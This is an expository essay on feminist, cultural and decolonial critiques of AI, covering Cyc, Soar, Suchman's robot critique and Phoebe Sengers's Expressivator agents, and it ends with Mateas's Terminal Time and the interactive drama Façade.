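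Feminist critics of AI argued that its supposedly universal reasoner is a particular kind of person, usually an educated, professional Western man. Philosophers often write "S knows that p", where S can be anyone and p is a fact. Adam and Furnival, in *Designing Intersections-Designing Subjectivity* (1995), follow the philosopher Lorraine Code in objecting that this formula obscures who the knower is. The identity of S may matter a great deal when p is "the manager was only being friendly", even though it hardly matters when p is "the kettle is hot".

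### Whose common sense is in Cyc?

Alison Adam, who taught in a British university's computing department, asked in *Artificial Knowing* (1998) who the knower was, the S in "S knows that p", in two large AI projects, Cyc and Soar.

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in Texas in 1984. Expert systems of the time failed outside their narrow subjects; for example, a medical program might ask a man if he was pregnant. Lenat thought such programs needed common sense, so his team began typing in everyday facts for other programs to draw on, such as the fact that people have two arms and two legs. In 1990, he and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that they hoped that by 1999 nobody would think of buying a computer without Cyc. Keyes and Creel (2022), in *Artificial Knowing Otherwise*, say it became ready for commercial use in 2016.

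Lenat and Guha called Cyc's contents "consensus reality", by which they meant what everyone knows, "a professor, a waitress, a six-year-old child, or even a lawyer". Where people disagreed, the builders marked minority opinions as beliefs. Unmarked entries counted as knowledge and belonged to a world the builders named TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe. Rival theories could have equal standing only in subjects the builders considered inexact, such as economics.

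Adam argued that Cyc held the common sense of the mostly white, male, middle-class professionals who built it. According to one of its entries, a driver in mid- or late-twentieth-century America is unlikely to get a ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit. Adam objected that the risk also depends on the driver's age, race and gender, and on the car.

The entry might be true despite this objection. Suppose police ticket 1 in 1,000 such drivers from one group and 10 in 1,000 from another. A ticket is unlikely for both groups, although the second faces ten times the risk. But a program that used the entry to judge whether a driver's complaint of harassment was plausible would treat both groups alike, and the driver would have no way of knowing why. So a true statement can leave out what matters most to some of the people it covers. This is a useful warning to anyone who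 writes such entries, but it does not show that Cyc's contents were false.

Adam and Furnival also worried that Cyc might file the views of women, children or ethnic minorities under belief, along with rumour and superstition. They did not cite an entry where this had happened.

Cyc's builders discovered part of the problem for themselves when they could not keep a huge number of assertions consistent with one another. By the early 1990s they had divided the knowledge base into contexts called microtheories, so that vampires could exist in the context of *Dracula* and nowhere else. Microtheories let engineers represent conflicting points of view without drawing on feminist philosophy. But someone still has to decide which contexts to write and which one a program should use by default. Adam's question applies to those decisions, and making the assertions consistent does not answer it.

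Adam also shared Dreyfus's complaint that Cyc could hold only statements, whereas people learn much of what they know by having a body and growing up among others. She and Furnival also argue, as Dreyfus had not, that some people have much more of this missing bodily knowledge than others. They cite the sociologist Hilary Rose, who argued that traditional theories of knowledge overlook the work of caring for children and adults, most of which women do.

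### Soar and the students

Newell developed Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom as a successor to GPS. Like GPS, it searches for operators that lead to a goal. When its rules do not settle what to do next, it makes that question a subgoal and stores the answer as a new rule. In 1990 Newell proposed Soar as a candidate unified theory of human thinking.

Adam asked which humans the theory was about. The theory drew on Newell and Simon's studies of people who thought aloud as they solved puzzles. In one puzzle, each letter stands for a digit, D is 5, and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. The solver sees that T must be 0, carries 1 into the next column, and continues. According to Adam, the subjects were a few technically educated young men at one American university, probably white and middle-class, who worked on rather unnatural tasks.

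Adam's objection to the sample is reasonable when made against a psychologist. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan reviewed many cases in which results from Western students did not hold for people elsewhere, even for a simple optical illusion. But Adam did not show that women, or people without a degree, solve DONALD + GERALD differently. To find out, someone would have to give them the same puzzle and see whether Newell's model fitted them less well.

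Adam's better objection is to the conditions of the experiment. Newell and Simon's subjects worked alone, so the study could not have found that people solve problems by asking a friend. Keyes and Creel explain that Newell and Simon treated working alone as a precondition of rational problem-solving. Adam drew on the philosopher Annette Baier, who called human beings "second persons" because they become persons through years of depending on others. Adam's objection does not depend on Baier's theory, because a study of people working alone cannot show that thinking is solitary.

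Neither objection shows that Soar fails technically. Engineers used it to fly simulated aircraft in military training exercises, where it did not matter who had solved the puzzles. However, according to *Expert Systems*, a student project on Adam's book, she wrote that Soar could solve a chess problem but would break down if asked how to cook and collect the children from school most efficiently. As described, this is a scheduling problem, which planners handle well, though a planner would have more trouble if one of the children came out of school in tears.

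### Adam's feminist projects

Adam wanted to avoid both the pessimism of "nothing changes" and what she called a "fabulous feminist future" for AI. She described two modest projects.

One was an advice system on British sex discrimination law, which Chloe Furnival built for a master's degree in 1993. The designers imagined that people who suspected discrimination but knew little law would use it in public libraries, job centres and advice bureaux. The user described what had happened, and the program retrieved similar past cases and suggested what to do next.

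Legal expert systems usually estimated whether a case would succeed. This program left the decision to the user, because its designers thought that many women already doubted their own judgement and that a verdict from a machine might discourage them. The program was also meant to help them describe their experience in legal terms, for example by recognising that what a manager calls harmless flirtation may be sexual harassment. The designers accepted Collins's point that expert systems rely on their users to supply knowledge the systems lack. Since these users knew little law, the program referred them to a human adviser for whatever it could not interpret.

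Adam and Furnival did not have the time or money to test the program on the public, so nobody knows whether it encouraged anyone. They called it only a beginning. An earlier program, HYPO, also retrieved precedents without giving a verdict. Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built it in the 1980s to compare a dispute over trade secrets with past cases and produce arguments for both sides. Feminist theory contributed more to deciding who would use Adam and Furnival's program and why it should withhold a verdict than to how it worked.

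Adam's other project was a language program that would model how women repair misunderstandings in conversation. She said that the model described white, middle-class, Anglo-American speech and probably would not even fit Jewish speakers in New York. Cyc's builders could easily have labelled their own entries with the group they described.

The projects answer the question of whose knowledge a system contains but do not resolve the complaint about disembodiment, because neither program had a body.

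### How information was separated from bodies

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that a surgeon could copy someone's mind into a computer. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles was shocked to read this, and in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) she asked how anyone had come to think it possible. Her answer starts with the Macy conferences of 1946 to 1953, where mathematicians, engineers, brain scientists and anthropologists developed cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

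In 1948 Claude Shannon had given engineers a way to measure information. If a source sends message *i* with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the average information per message, in bits, is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If eight horses are equally likely to win a race, naming the winner takes three bits. This measure ignores the medium and the meaning of the message, so the number is the same whether the news arrives by telegraph or by flag, and whether or not the recipient has money on the race.

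At the conference in 1951, Donald MacKay, a British physicist, proposed a theory of information that included meaning. He held that a message informed people by changing what they were ready to do, so an engineer would have to examine the receiver to measure the information. Hayles argues that Shannon's definition won because it was easy to quantify and gave the same result in every setting. People then began to speak of information, and eventually of minds, as something that could pass unchanged from one material to another.

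Hayles's history shows that the separation of information from its medium began as a convenience for telephone engineers, but it cannot show that Moravec was wrong. Shannon said that meaning was irrelevant to the engineering problem, and his formula has no bearing on minds unless someone adds an argument that minds are patterns of information. Philosophers have made such arguments without relying on Shannon. Hayles insists that information always needs a medium, but a computer is a medium too. To refute Moravec, she needs the stronger claim that a mind depends on the particular medium of a living body, which is a question for biology and philosophy more than for history.

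Some feminists welcomed what Hayles feared. In *Automating Gender*, Halberstam (1991) argued that cybernetics had blurred the boundaries between mind and body and between reason and everything else, although intelligent machines were expected to strengthen these divisions and the rule of reason. Halberstam also argued that thinking machines help to show that people construct gender.

### Robots that seem to stand alone

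In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, Suchman argued that giving a robot a face and arms can bring back the old ideal, even though it seems an obvious remedy for a disembodied mind. She examined two robots from MIT, Brooks's humanoid Cog and Cynthia Breazeal's Kismet, a mechanical head that responded to people with facial expressions. Their designers had added bodies, emotions and social behaviour to intelligence, but they still tried to put all of these inside one self-contained machine and measured success by how independently it seemed to act. Suchman thought this reproduced a European and American picture of the person as an autonomous individual.

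In photographs and films such robots seem to act by themselves. Cearns, summarising Suchman, notes that people can see how much labour and supporting equipment the robots need when they are being stored or repaired. Suchman also complained that Brooks's "situated" robots had physical surroundings but hardly any social ones, whereas she had used the word to cover both.

Suchman is questioning what the designers claim to have made. An engineer may reply that every working machine needs maintenance, and that a vacuum cleaner is no less useful for being plugged in, which is true but doesn't answer her. If Kismet's charm depends on the person talking to it, a test that credits all of the behaviour to Kismet measures the wrong thing. One could check whether it does by having different people talk to the same robot.

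Lifelike machines need not embody this ideal. Cearns describes a 2018 Buddhist memorial service in Japan for more than a hundred robot dogs. The priest chanted from the Lotus Sutra to comfort the dogs' spirits before freeing them from their mechanical bodies. The ceremony expressed the owners' attachment to the dogs, and no one had to believe the dogs had been independent.

### Colonial and relational critiques

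Decolonial theorists study how the unequal relations of colonial rule have outlasted it. *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac, applies this work to AI. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, the London AI company, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry. The paper describes people in poorer countries labelling data for low pay, companies testing systems where the law protects people less, and a few rich countries writing most of the ethical guidelines. One of its examples is the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which worked on elections in Kenya and Nigeria before it became notorious in Britain and the United States.

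Adam asked whose mind the machine copies, while Mohamed, Png and Isaac mostly ask who does the work and who bears the risk. They use colonial history to explain how work and risk are distributed, but the evidence for that distribution is in present contracts, wages and laws. Someone who rejects the historical explanation can still check whether a company tested its product on people who could not sue.

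In *Algorithmic Injustice* (2021), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues, like Adam, that people become who they are through other people. She draws on African philosophy as well as feminism. In her view, engineers who sort people and make predictions about them treat individuals as separate and fixed, and look for a technical adjustment when the result is unfair. She wants engineers to start with the people a system is most likely to harm, and to try to understand a situation before making predictions from it.

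In a case that fits this argument, Cearns reports that a British local authority used software to combine data from several public agencies, including data on parents' finances and mental health, into a risk profile for every child. Officials disagreed about whether the software should inform social workers or replace some of their decisions. A social worker can use a score to identify a family, but she cannot learn from it that the mother lost her job because nobody would look after the baby.

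Some evidence suggests that such predictions are also poor. In a 2020 study by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 160 teams used thousands of facts about more than 4,000 American families to predict how the children and their parents would fare. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. This supports Birhane's caution about prediction but does not establish her theory of persons, because the data may have been too noisy or too limited for any theory to predict well.

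In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to movements that descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. In her 2026 survey, Cearns likewise links modern ideas of intelligence to Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who tied it to heredity and social rank. Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers cannot test a system properly if its makers won't say what it is for, which is a good argument regardless of this history.

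### Babies and bathwater

Hayes, Ford and Agnew (1994) had already replied to such critics in *On Babies and Bathwater*, published in *AI Magazine*. They told a fable about two healthy babies, Representation Baby and Science Baby, and two dangerous nannies. Situated Nanny stood for the researchers around Suchman, Agre and Brooks. Radical Social Constructivist Nanny, or RadNanny, stood for sociologists of science, whom they called a cult. Hayes was a leading researcher on knowledge representation, so he was partly defending his own field.

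Hayes, Ford and Agnew also had serious arguments behind the joke. They accused Situated Nanny of confusing mental representations with texts or pictures that a person consciously consults. Like Vera and Simon, they held that representations need not be conscious, and they added that representations can depend on social context. They asked where the knowledge of plumbing is when a plumber and a customer are in a kitchen. If the plumber leaves, nobody in the kitchen can answer questions about hot-water cylinders, so they concluded that the knowledge must have been in the plumber's head. They allowed that what his thoughts mean might depend on his society, but saw this as no reason to deny that he has them.

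They had a different argument against RadNanny, which was that she trusts her own observations but refuses to let scientists trust theirs. She claims that scientists' beliefs owe little to the natural world, but she bases this on watching scientists, who are part of that world.

In the fable, the three authors also conceded that the nursery "did need some tidying up" and that people often act without a plan. For example, they said, a driver could get from downtown San Francisco to the airport by finding the right highway and staying in the left-hand lane. They called how much people plan an empirical question.

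In 1999 Sengers replied that this was a caricature. She wrote that scholars in science studies generally take no position on whether science is arbitrary, and that the fable supported its version with quotations taken out of context. She also noticed that the babies were male and lived in leisure, while the villains were working-class women. Her main complaint was that Hayes, Ford and Agnew had merged a dispute about how to build agents with the "science wars" of the 1990s, in which some scientists accused cultural critics of denying reality and the critics accused the scientists of ignoring their own assumptions. As a result, a reader who disliked sociologists could dismiss situated robots without considering whether they worked.

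She was right about the merger, since Brooks's robots owe nothing to sociology. But the caricature had a basis in Collins's 1981 statement, which the fable quotes, that the natural world has "a small or nonexistent role" in the construction of scientific knowledge. Collins meant this largely as a methodological rule that sociologists should study a scientific dispute as if nature did not settle it, but few engineers would have guessed that from the sentence.

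Adam and Furnival are open to the same charge. They doubt that physicists can verify their claims by appeal to the real world any more than economists can. If they were right, Adam could not correct Cyc by citing how the police treat different drivers. Her case against Cyc needs such facts, and it is stronger on Haraway's terms, which allow some accounts to be better than others. She also does not need to deny that people have representations. She could accept that the plumber's knowledge is in his head and still ask why the engineers had interviewed only plumbers.

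### From origins to evidence

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Cultural critics commit it if they conclude that an idea is false or will fail solely because educated Western men invented it.

The origin of a claim does matter when it is the claim's only support. Cyc's builders had little evidence that everyone shared their common sense beyond their agreement with each other. Once Adam had described who they were, that agreement was much weaker evidence. The entries might still be true, but the builders would have to ask other people whether they agreed.

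To affect a design, a critic therefore has to find the narrow assumption in a particular program or dataset and say whom or what it will fail. Somebody then has to measure the failure, preferably against an alternative. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this for commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. Standard collections of test images mostly showed lighter-skinned faces. In 2018 they reported that the programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The companies didn't need a view about Western reason to fix this, and they greatly reduced the errors within about a year.

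Birhane and Vinay Prabhu provided similar evidence about data. They examined a collection of 80 million small images that researchers had used for years to train vision systems, and found racist and misogynist slurs among its labels. The collection's makers had automatically taken nouns from a dictionary-like database and searched the web for matching pictures. MIT withdrew the collection in 2020.

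Better data would not satisfy every critic. Keyes and Creel point out that technology companies responded to complaints of bias in face recognition by collecting images of more varied faces, which extended surveillance to more people. This objection is to the system's purpose, so error rates cannot settle it. The relevant evidence is how the system affects people when it works.

Hayles offers no evidence of either kind, and did not set out to. Suchman's book on humanlike machines has less of it than her recordings of people using a photocopier, which showed exactly where communication between the users and the machine failed. Sengers thought cultural critics had little influence on engineers because they usually stop at criticism. In her view, a new metaphor is justified by leading to a new machine, even if the old metaphor wasn't wrong.

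Keyes and Creel try to take this further step for machine learning. They discuss, among other designs, a search method by Rodrigo Ochigame. An ordinary search for papers on climate change might return nine from North America and Western Europe and one from Latin America. Ochigame's method mixes the highest-ranked papers from each region, so that the first ten come from at least four regions. It keeps the underlying ranking and only adds a rule about what to display. Engineers with the usual goal of returning the most relevant result had no reason to include such a rule. Keyes and Creel do not report whether people who see the mixed list read more widely. An experiment could test this by giving one group of readers the mixed list and another the ordinary one.

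## Agents designed from cultural theory, 1996–2005

Sengers wanted cultural critics to go on from criticising AI to building it, and she tried this herself as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, where she worked in both computer science and a programme in literary and cultural theory. In *Fabricated Subjects* (1996), an essay posted to a mailing list, she complained that AI researchers regarded their agents as autonomous beings, though they had made them using the techniques of mass production. In her thesis, *Anti-Boxology* (1998), she developed this complaint into an argument about how to build agents, and then into a program.

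### Two theories of the self

Sengers argued that anyone who designs an agent also takes a position on what it is to be a person. She found in classical AI the idea of the self held by René Descartes, who proved his own existence from the fact that he was thinking. Reason matters much more to this self than the body and emotions do. Newell, for example, defined an agent as a set of actions, a set of goals and a body. He added a principle of rationality, under which the agent selects actions to attain its goals. He meant this to describe people as well as computers.

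Sengers objected that on this definition a person who acts irrationally is a faulty agent. A theorist can avoid this conclusion by redescribing the behaviour, so that someone who harms himself is rationally pursuing the goal of harming himself. But if the theorist can find a suitable goal for any behaviour, the theory no longer predicts anything unless there is independent evidence of what the goal was.

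Alternative AI models the self as a bundle of drives that compete for one body, with no reasoner in charge. Brooks's layered robots are the obvious example. Sengers preferred this model to Descartes's, but she thought alternative AI had only partly put agents back into their surroundings. Its builders considered the objects a robot meets, and sometimes other robots, but not the people who design it, pay for it and watch it.

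Those people still have an influence when they are left out. Suppose a robot's camera triggers one walking style on carpet and another everywhere else. The program may contain no symbol for carpet, but its designer had to divide the world into carpet and everything else to write it. Likewise, the designer of a robot dog decides that it has activities called "play fetch" and "beg", which are categories people use to describe what dogs do.

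Sengers's evidence for the link between agent designs and ideas of the self is mostly that they resemble each other. She acknowledged that classical researchers did not deny that people have bodies, and a team could build a planner without holding any particular view of Descartes. The resemblance does not show that philosophy caused the designs, but it only had to be suggestive for her purpose, which was to find new technical ideas.

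### How the Woggles fell apart

Sengers also had the practical complaint that artificial creatures looked wrong. Classical researchers divided an agent by function, with separate teams for vision, language and planning, and left joining the parts for later. As a result, an agent might say a word it could not understand, or visibly notice an object and then behave as if it hadn't. Alternative researchers, like Brooks with his layers, divided the agent into behaviours, such as sleeping or hunting, that could run almost independently.

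She knew from experience what happened next. In 1992 she and her colleagues, a group of thirteen, built *The Edge of Intention*, a simulated world of small bouncing creatures called Woggles. The team wrote behaviours for sleeping, dancing, moping, fighting and playing follow-the-leader, and each of them was a pleasure to watch. Then they put the behaviours together:

- Woggles did incompatible things at once, such as fighting and sleeping. The team called this "emergent nightmares".
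- A Woggle that something had startled awake might carry on with its eyes shut.
- Some switched so often that nobody could tell what they were doing, while others failed to switch when they obviously should have.
- Some alternated between two behaviours until something in their surroundings changed.

With a deadline approaching, the team allowed only one major behaviour at a time and reset the body between behaviours, so that each Woggle opened its eyes, stopped trembling and stood up straight. This helped, but the problems kept coming back. Bryan Loyall, who had designed the programming language, blamed many of them on a bug in how it handled conflicting goals. Sengers accepted that the bug might be partly responsible but reported that substantial problems remained in the corrected version. Brooks had met a similar limit with his robots and described building one that combined more than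 a dozen behaviours as an open challenge.

Sengers borrowed the word "boxology" from two agent researchers, Paolo Petta and Robert Trappl, who had used it to make fun of the desire to understand everything as tidy boxes with little interaction. She thought boxology made the trouble unavoidable:

1. The designer of an artificial dog begins by dividing what dogs do into a few activities, such as eating, sleeping and playing fetch.
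2. Real dogs do a great deal that belongs to none of these, and they drift from one to another without a clear boundary.
3. The programmer writes each activity separately, because nobody could understand or correct the program otherwise.
4. Everything the artificial dog does therefore comes from one of the chosen activities.
5. So the observer sees either abrupt jumps between recognisable activities or a jumble of actions from several.

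Sengers concluded that this was a dead end for AI as it stood, since programmers could not give up step 3. The steps don't quite support that conclusion, because a programmer can write extra code for falling asleep, which belongs to neither waking nor sleeping, and still keep the program in manageable parts. Sengers's own solution, in a thesis with "anti-boxology" in its title, was similar. She added more boxes, though of an unusual sort.

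### Schizophrenia, factories and hospitals

Sengers called the defect schizophrenia, by which she meant that an agent switches abruptly and mechanically between recognisable behaviours or mixes them incoherently. The word describes how the agent looks to an observer and does not imply that it has delusions, suffers or has several personalities. She took the word partly from cultural theorists, who had used it for the fragmented experience of modern life. She warned that schizophrenia is a serious illness, and that she did not mean to make light of it or recommend treatment. "Incoherence" would have been a safer name, but it would have hidden the comparisons from which she took her ideas.

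Sengers compared agent building with factory work. Around 1900 the engineer Frederick Taylor began having observers time each movement that workers made, work out the "one best way" to do a job, and require everyone to do it that way. Someone who had once made a whole article now repeated a few motions all day. The Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács wrote that Taylor's methods separated even the worker's psychological qualities from the rest of his personality. Sengers thought agent builders treated a dog much as Taylor treated a worker. They observed its activity, divided it into units, perfected each unit separately and then expected the whole to reappear.

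The analogy with Taylorism fails at the point that mattered most to Taylor's critics. A factory worker suffers because the job uses a small part of him and ignores the rest, whereas a simulated dog has only the parts that somebody programmed. Sengers remarked that the mindless, repetitive work that people cannot bear is perfect for robots. She does have evidence of a historical link, citing the historian Michael Mahoney, who found software engineers arguing about how to apply Taylor's principles while taking their value for granted. But her account of the Woggles does not depend on the comparison with Taylorism.

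She found a remedy in the comparison with psychiatry. In 1991 she had spent a week in hospital for depression, and came away thinking that the more closely the staff observed and categorised patients, the less they understood them. In the 1960s the psychiatrist R. D. Laing and his allies, known as anti-psychiatrists, had similarly argued that a patient becomes incomprehensible when reduced to a list of symptoms, and that doctors should try to see how the behaviour fits into a life. One of Laing's cases was a woman who believed that other people controlled her thoughts, and whose parents regularly told her that they knew better than she did what she was thinking.

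Some anti-psychiatrists went further and treated schizophrenia as little more than a label that families and doctors impose. Sengers noted evidence against this, including the higher rate of the illness among patients' relatives, even those raised apart from them. Her argument depends only on the claim that behaviour is easier to understand in context than as a list.

Sengers connected this claim to the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who held that people explain objects by cause and effect but understand each other through stories that connect events over time and supply motives. Observers try to understand an artificial dog the same way, but fail because its designers wrote each behaviour without reference to what came before. In *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents* (2004), Sengers wrote that designers had been trying to connect the parts of the agent's code, and proposed instead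 giving the audience enough cues to connect the behaviours themselves.

### The Expressivator

She built this idea into the Expressivator, an extension of Hap. Loyall and Joseph Bates had created Hap as a language for animated characters, and the team had used it for the Woggles. A Hap programmer gives a character goals, such as "dance", and writes behaviours for pursuing each one. A behaviour consists of physical actions, further goals and the conditions under which it makes sense. Hap pursues higher-priority goals first, and the programmer can mark two goals as incompatible. As in most such systems, a behaviour starts with no information about which one it is replacing, or why.

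The Expressivator first changes the units. In place of actions and behaviours, the designer works with signs and signifiers, which she defines by what the audience is likely to make of them:

| Unit | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | A few movements that viewers will probably interpret in a particular way | Noticing a possible insult |
| Low-level signifier | A combination of signs and actions that conveys an immediate activity | Banging its head |
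| High-level signifier | A combination of low-level signifiers that conveys a longer activity | Exploring the world |

When the character has made the movements for a sign, the program stores a record with a label, the time and any details, such as who gave an insult. A viewer has to see the character hit its head several times before she realises what it is doing, so the program records that the character has conveyed head-banging only after those repetitions, not when the code for it starts running. Other behaviours can check these records before they act. The records are still the designer's guesses, because the program cannot detect whether anybody noticed the sign.

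Transitions then link one signifier to the next. Each has two parts, a trigger and a daemon. The trigger runs in the background and checks for a combination of circumstances, such as the character exploring while an enemy approaches. When it finds one, it records which behaviour should stop, which should replace it and the reason, such as "afraid_of_overseer". The daemon is a behaviour that takes control when that reason is recorded and acts it out before the new behaviour begins.

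To do this, a transition has to interfere with other behaviours, which Hap's programmers normally tried to avoid. Sengers therefore added what she called meta-level controls. These let a behaviour check which others are running or have run recently, stop them, or start new ones. The behaviour can also change another behaviour's settings, add a piece to it, move a piece elsewhere, or cut off its control of the body. For example, if fear has made the character start a job, the transition can insert nervous glances into the job.

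In the thesis, Sengers first used transitions only to smooth the change from one behaviour to another. She found that this kept agents from looking obviously bad but did not necessarily make them look good. After analysing *Luxo Jr.*, Pixar's 1986 short film about two desk lamps, and turning to Bruner's psychology, she used transitions to show why a character was changing behaviour. She also advised designers to keep the behaviours as simple as possible, because viewers seldom notice the subtleties that please a programmer.

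### The Patient starts to exercise

Sengers tested the Expressivator with *The Industrial Graveyard*, a simulated junkyard where another lamp, the Patient, lives out its last days. A guard called the Overseer supervises the Patient for the Acme Sanitation and Healthcare Maintenance Organization. Sengers wrote the Patient in the Expressivator and the Overseer in ordinary Hap.

The user plays an auditor who checks that the Overseer is intervening enough. She can move a surveillance camera and order the Overseer to harass the Patient, but she cannot help the Patient. An on-screen graph shows how good the Patient is being, which the program calculates from how little its joints move, so a motionless Patient scores highest. Whatever the user does, the Overseer eventually kills the Patient. Sengers wanted people to feel what it is like to judge somebody by a measurement, and to notice how much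 a virtual world's author decides for them.

At one point the Patient is reading a schedule of activities on the fence. The Overseer comes up behind it, changes the time to ten o'clock, and makes the Patient exercise, the activity scheduled for that hour.

Without a transition, the Patient begins to exercise as soon as it senses the Overseer. As problem-solving this is excellent, since the response is correct and immediate. But a viewer sees a lamp reading a notice and then, for no visible reason, jumping about. With the transition, the scene goes as follows:

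| What the Patient does | What a viewer can infer |
|---|---|
| Reads the schedule | It is absorbed in reading |
| Glances at the Overseer and goes back to reading | It hasn't taken in who is there, because it is normally terrified of the Overseer |
| Starts, and looks round again | Now it has |
| Checks the time and then the schedule | The Overseer's arrival has something to do with what the Patient should be doing at ten |
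| Whirls round to face the Overseer and exercises frantically | It is exercising out of fear |
| Slows down as the Overseer leaves | It had no wish to exercise |

The glance depends on earlier scenes. A viewer who had not seen the Patient cower would have no reason to find its calm strange and might miss the joke. This is what Sengers meant when she said that the meaning of a movement depends on its context. The frantic exercising shows the effect of the meta-level controls, because without them the exercise behaviour would have looked the same whether the Patient was frightened or bored.

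However, the double take is a performance for the audience's benefit. The program can detect the Overseer immediately, as the version without a transition shows, but the designer delays the Patient's reaction. The designer also chooses the reason that a transition shows. The Expressivator does not guarantee that this reason matches the conditions that triggered the change, although a careful designer would make sure that it did.

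### What Sengers tested

Sengers did not run a controlled user study of the Expressivator. In her thesis acknowledgements, she thanks a colleague for help with designing one, "which unfortunately never came into being". Her evidence that the system works is a close description of scenes like the one above. She acknowledged that this evidence gave a basis for better understanding but did not show that anyone had understood better.

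She also reported that viewers sometimes could not interpret the Patient's simplest movements. If a sigh looks like a cough, the signs and transitions serve no purpose. Hap made this worse because it separated the character's mind from its body. The mind issued a command and the body carried it out on its own schedule, so the designer could not precisely control the timing, which is mostly what makes a double take readable.

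A study would not have been hard to design. One group could watch the scene with the transition and another without it, and both could then say why the Patient started exercising. The study would also need a third version, in which the Patient makes the same amount of extra movement but none of it relates to the reason for exercising. Otherwise viewers might prefer the scene with the transition just because it is longer and livelier.

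Sengers gave figures for how many transitions she had to write. A character with *n* behaviours has *n*(*n* − 1) possible switches between them, so the number of transitions could grow much faster than the number of behaviours. The Patient had 8 high-level signifiers, which allow 56 switches, but she needed only 15 transitions because many switches never made sense and some transitions could lead to a behaviour from any other. She wrote 25 more for the 16 low-level signifiers, since these needed transitions only within the same larger activity. These figures are encouraging, but they come from one lamp with a fixed story. She also found that explicit control over which behaviour stopped and which started saved her hours of adjustment, which could help programmers with no interest in narrative too.

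It is less clear that she needed cultural theory to invent transitions. Animators have long used anticipation, a small preparatory movement that tells the audience what is coming, and John Lasseter, who directed *Luxo Jr.*, recommended it to computer animators in 1987. Bates's group drew on Disney's methods from the start. Bruce Blumberg's artificial dog at MIT already had a mechanism that let inactive behaviours influence the dog's movements while another behaviour was active. Someone who had read Lasseter and was dissatisfied with the Woggles could have invented transitions. Cultural theory contributed more to the setting, because someone trying only to make a lamp expressive would have had no reason to put it in an institution and ask the user to help persecute it.

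### Replies in *Electronic Book Review*

The online journal *Electronic Book Review* published Sengers's essay on the Expressivator with two responses, one of them by Suchman. Suchman wrote that she had followed the story about schizophrenia with growing interest until the essay abruptly switched to an account of systems-building. The two halves seemed to her to fit together uneasily. She suggested retelling the project in the way Sengers recommends at the end of the essay, by treating an agent as a communication from a designer to an audience.

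This is a reasonable complaint about the essay and, to some extent, the work. A programmer could skip Laing and Taylor and still implement signs, transitions and meta-level controls from the remaining pages. Sengers had already invited readers of her thesis to use the technology even if they found the philosophy implausible.

Suchman also doubted that life is a story that an omniscient author could write. In *Phoebe Sengers responds in turn* (2004), Sengers agreed that life is not a story, and added that "by extension, the Patient is not alive". She learned from anti-psychiatry that AI researchers should not assume they can cleanly understand a life and then implement it. The thesis begins with the dream of a creature that is alive on its own terms, but in her reply Sengers defends a more modest project, a representation of such a creature.

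Michael Mateas, another member of Bates's group, was more sympathetic. In *Michael Mateas responds* he compared what Sengers called socially situated AI with his own approach, which he called Expressive AI. He and Sengers also discussed whether Agre's critical technical practice should combine only AI and cultural theory or also include art, as Mateas wanted.

In her replies, Sengers also called *Petit Mal* "interpretationally plastic". This two-wheeled robot by the artist Simon Penny approached gallery visitors and backed away from them. Her description does not fit easily with her theory of agents as communication. A designer who wants the Patient to convey a message has failed if half the audience thinks it is exercising for fun, but a robot in a gallery may be better if people disagree about whether it is curious or shy. Designers therefore need to decide how much disagreement they want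 before they can judge whether an agent has succeeded.

Warren Sack wrote programs such as *Conversation Map*, which took large numbers of messages from an online discussion group and drew a picture of who replied to whom and about what. Sengers and Mateas both considered his work close to their own.

### Expressive AI and a machine for biased history

Sengers had started with a technical failure and looked for its cultural causes, whereas Mateas started with something an artist wanted to express and looked for a program that would make it possible. He held that such a program needs both interpretive affordances, the features that help an audience make sense of what it is doing, and authorial affordances, the ways it lets an author put her intentions into it. If a character has an expressive sigh but the author can't make it sigh at the right moment, she can't use the sigh to express what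 she intends. If she can build an elaborate model of the character's moods but none of it shows, the audience can't interpret it.

In these terms, a transition gives the viewer an interpretive affordance, by showing the reason for a change, and the programmer an authorial one, by providing a definite place to put it. Programmers of the Woggles had neither, because the switching depended on priorities and conditions scattered through the code.

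Mateas made *Terminal Time* with the artists Steffi Domike and Paul Vanouse in the late 1990s. It produced short documentary films about the previous thousand years. The audience answered multiple-choice questions about its beliefs by clapping, and a meter detected the loudest answer. The program then chose an ideology to match these answers and exaggerated it. If the audience seemed hostile to religion, for example, the program took on goals such as showing that religious authorities persecute thinkers. It searched its store of historical events for ones it could present this way, such as the burning of the philosopher Giordano Bruno in 1600. It then arranged them into a story and added narration, pictures and music.

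*Terminal Time* organised its facts using Cyc's most general categories. Cyc's builders had meant to record what everyone agrees on, but the makers of *Terminal Time* used the categories to tell each audience a different history. They usually showed two films in one session, so that people who had clapped for different answers could see how much the history changed. Viewers could then recognise the bias, which is difficult with a single documentary that has a confident tone. This depends on the films being exaggerated, because using the same methods to flatter an audience more subtly would produce propaganda.

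### *Façade*

Mateas then spent about five years making *Façade*, an interactive drama, with Andrew Stern, a designer of virtual pets. They released it for free in 2005. The player visits two old friends, Grace and Trip, for drinks at their flat and gets drawn into the troubles of their failing marriage. She can walk around, pick things up and type whatever she likes. After about twenty minutes, the couple separate, make up or throw her out.

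Mateas and Stern wrote the characters in ABL, short for A Behavior Language. Like the Expressivator, it extends Hap. It lets an author write one behaviour for both characters together, so that Grace can interrupt Trip on cue and both can react to the player in the middle of a line. The program handles a typed remark roughly like this:

1. Hand-written rules turn the remark into one of a few dozen simple acts, such as agreeing, criticising, flirting or mentioning a topic.
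2. The current scene, or "beat", determines what this act means. If Grace is fishing for compliments about her decorating, "it looks great" counts as taking her side against Trip.
3. The characters perform a suitable reaction and then return to what they were doing.
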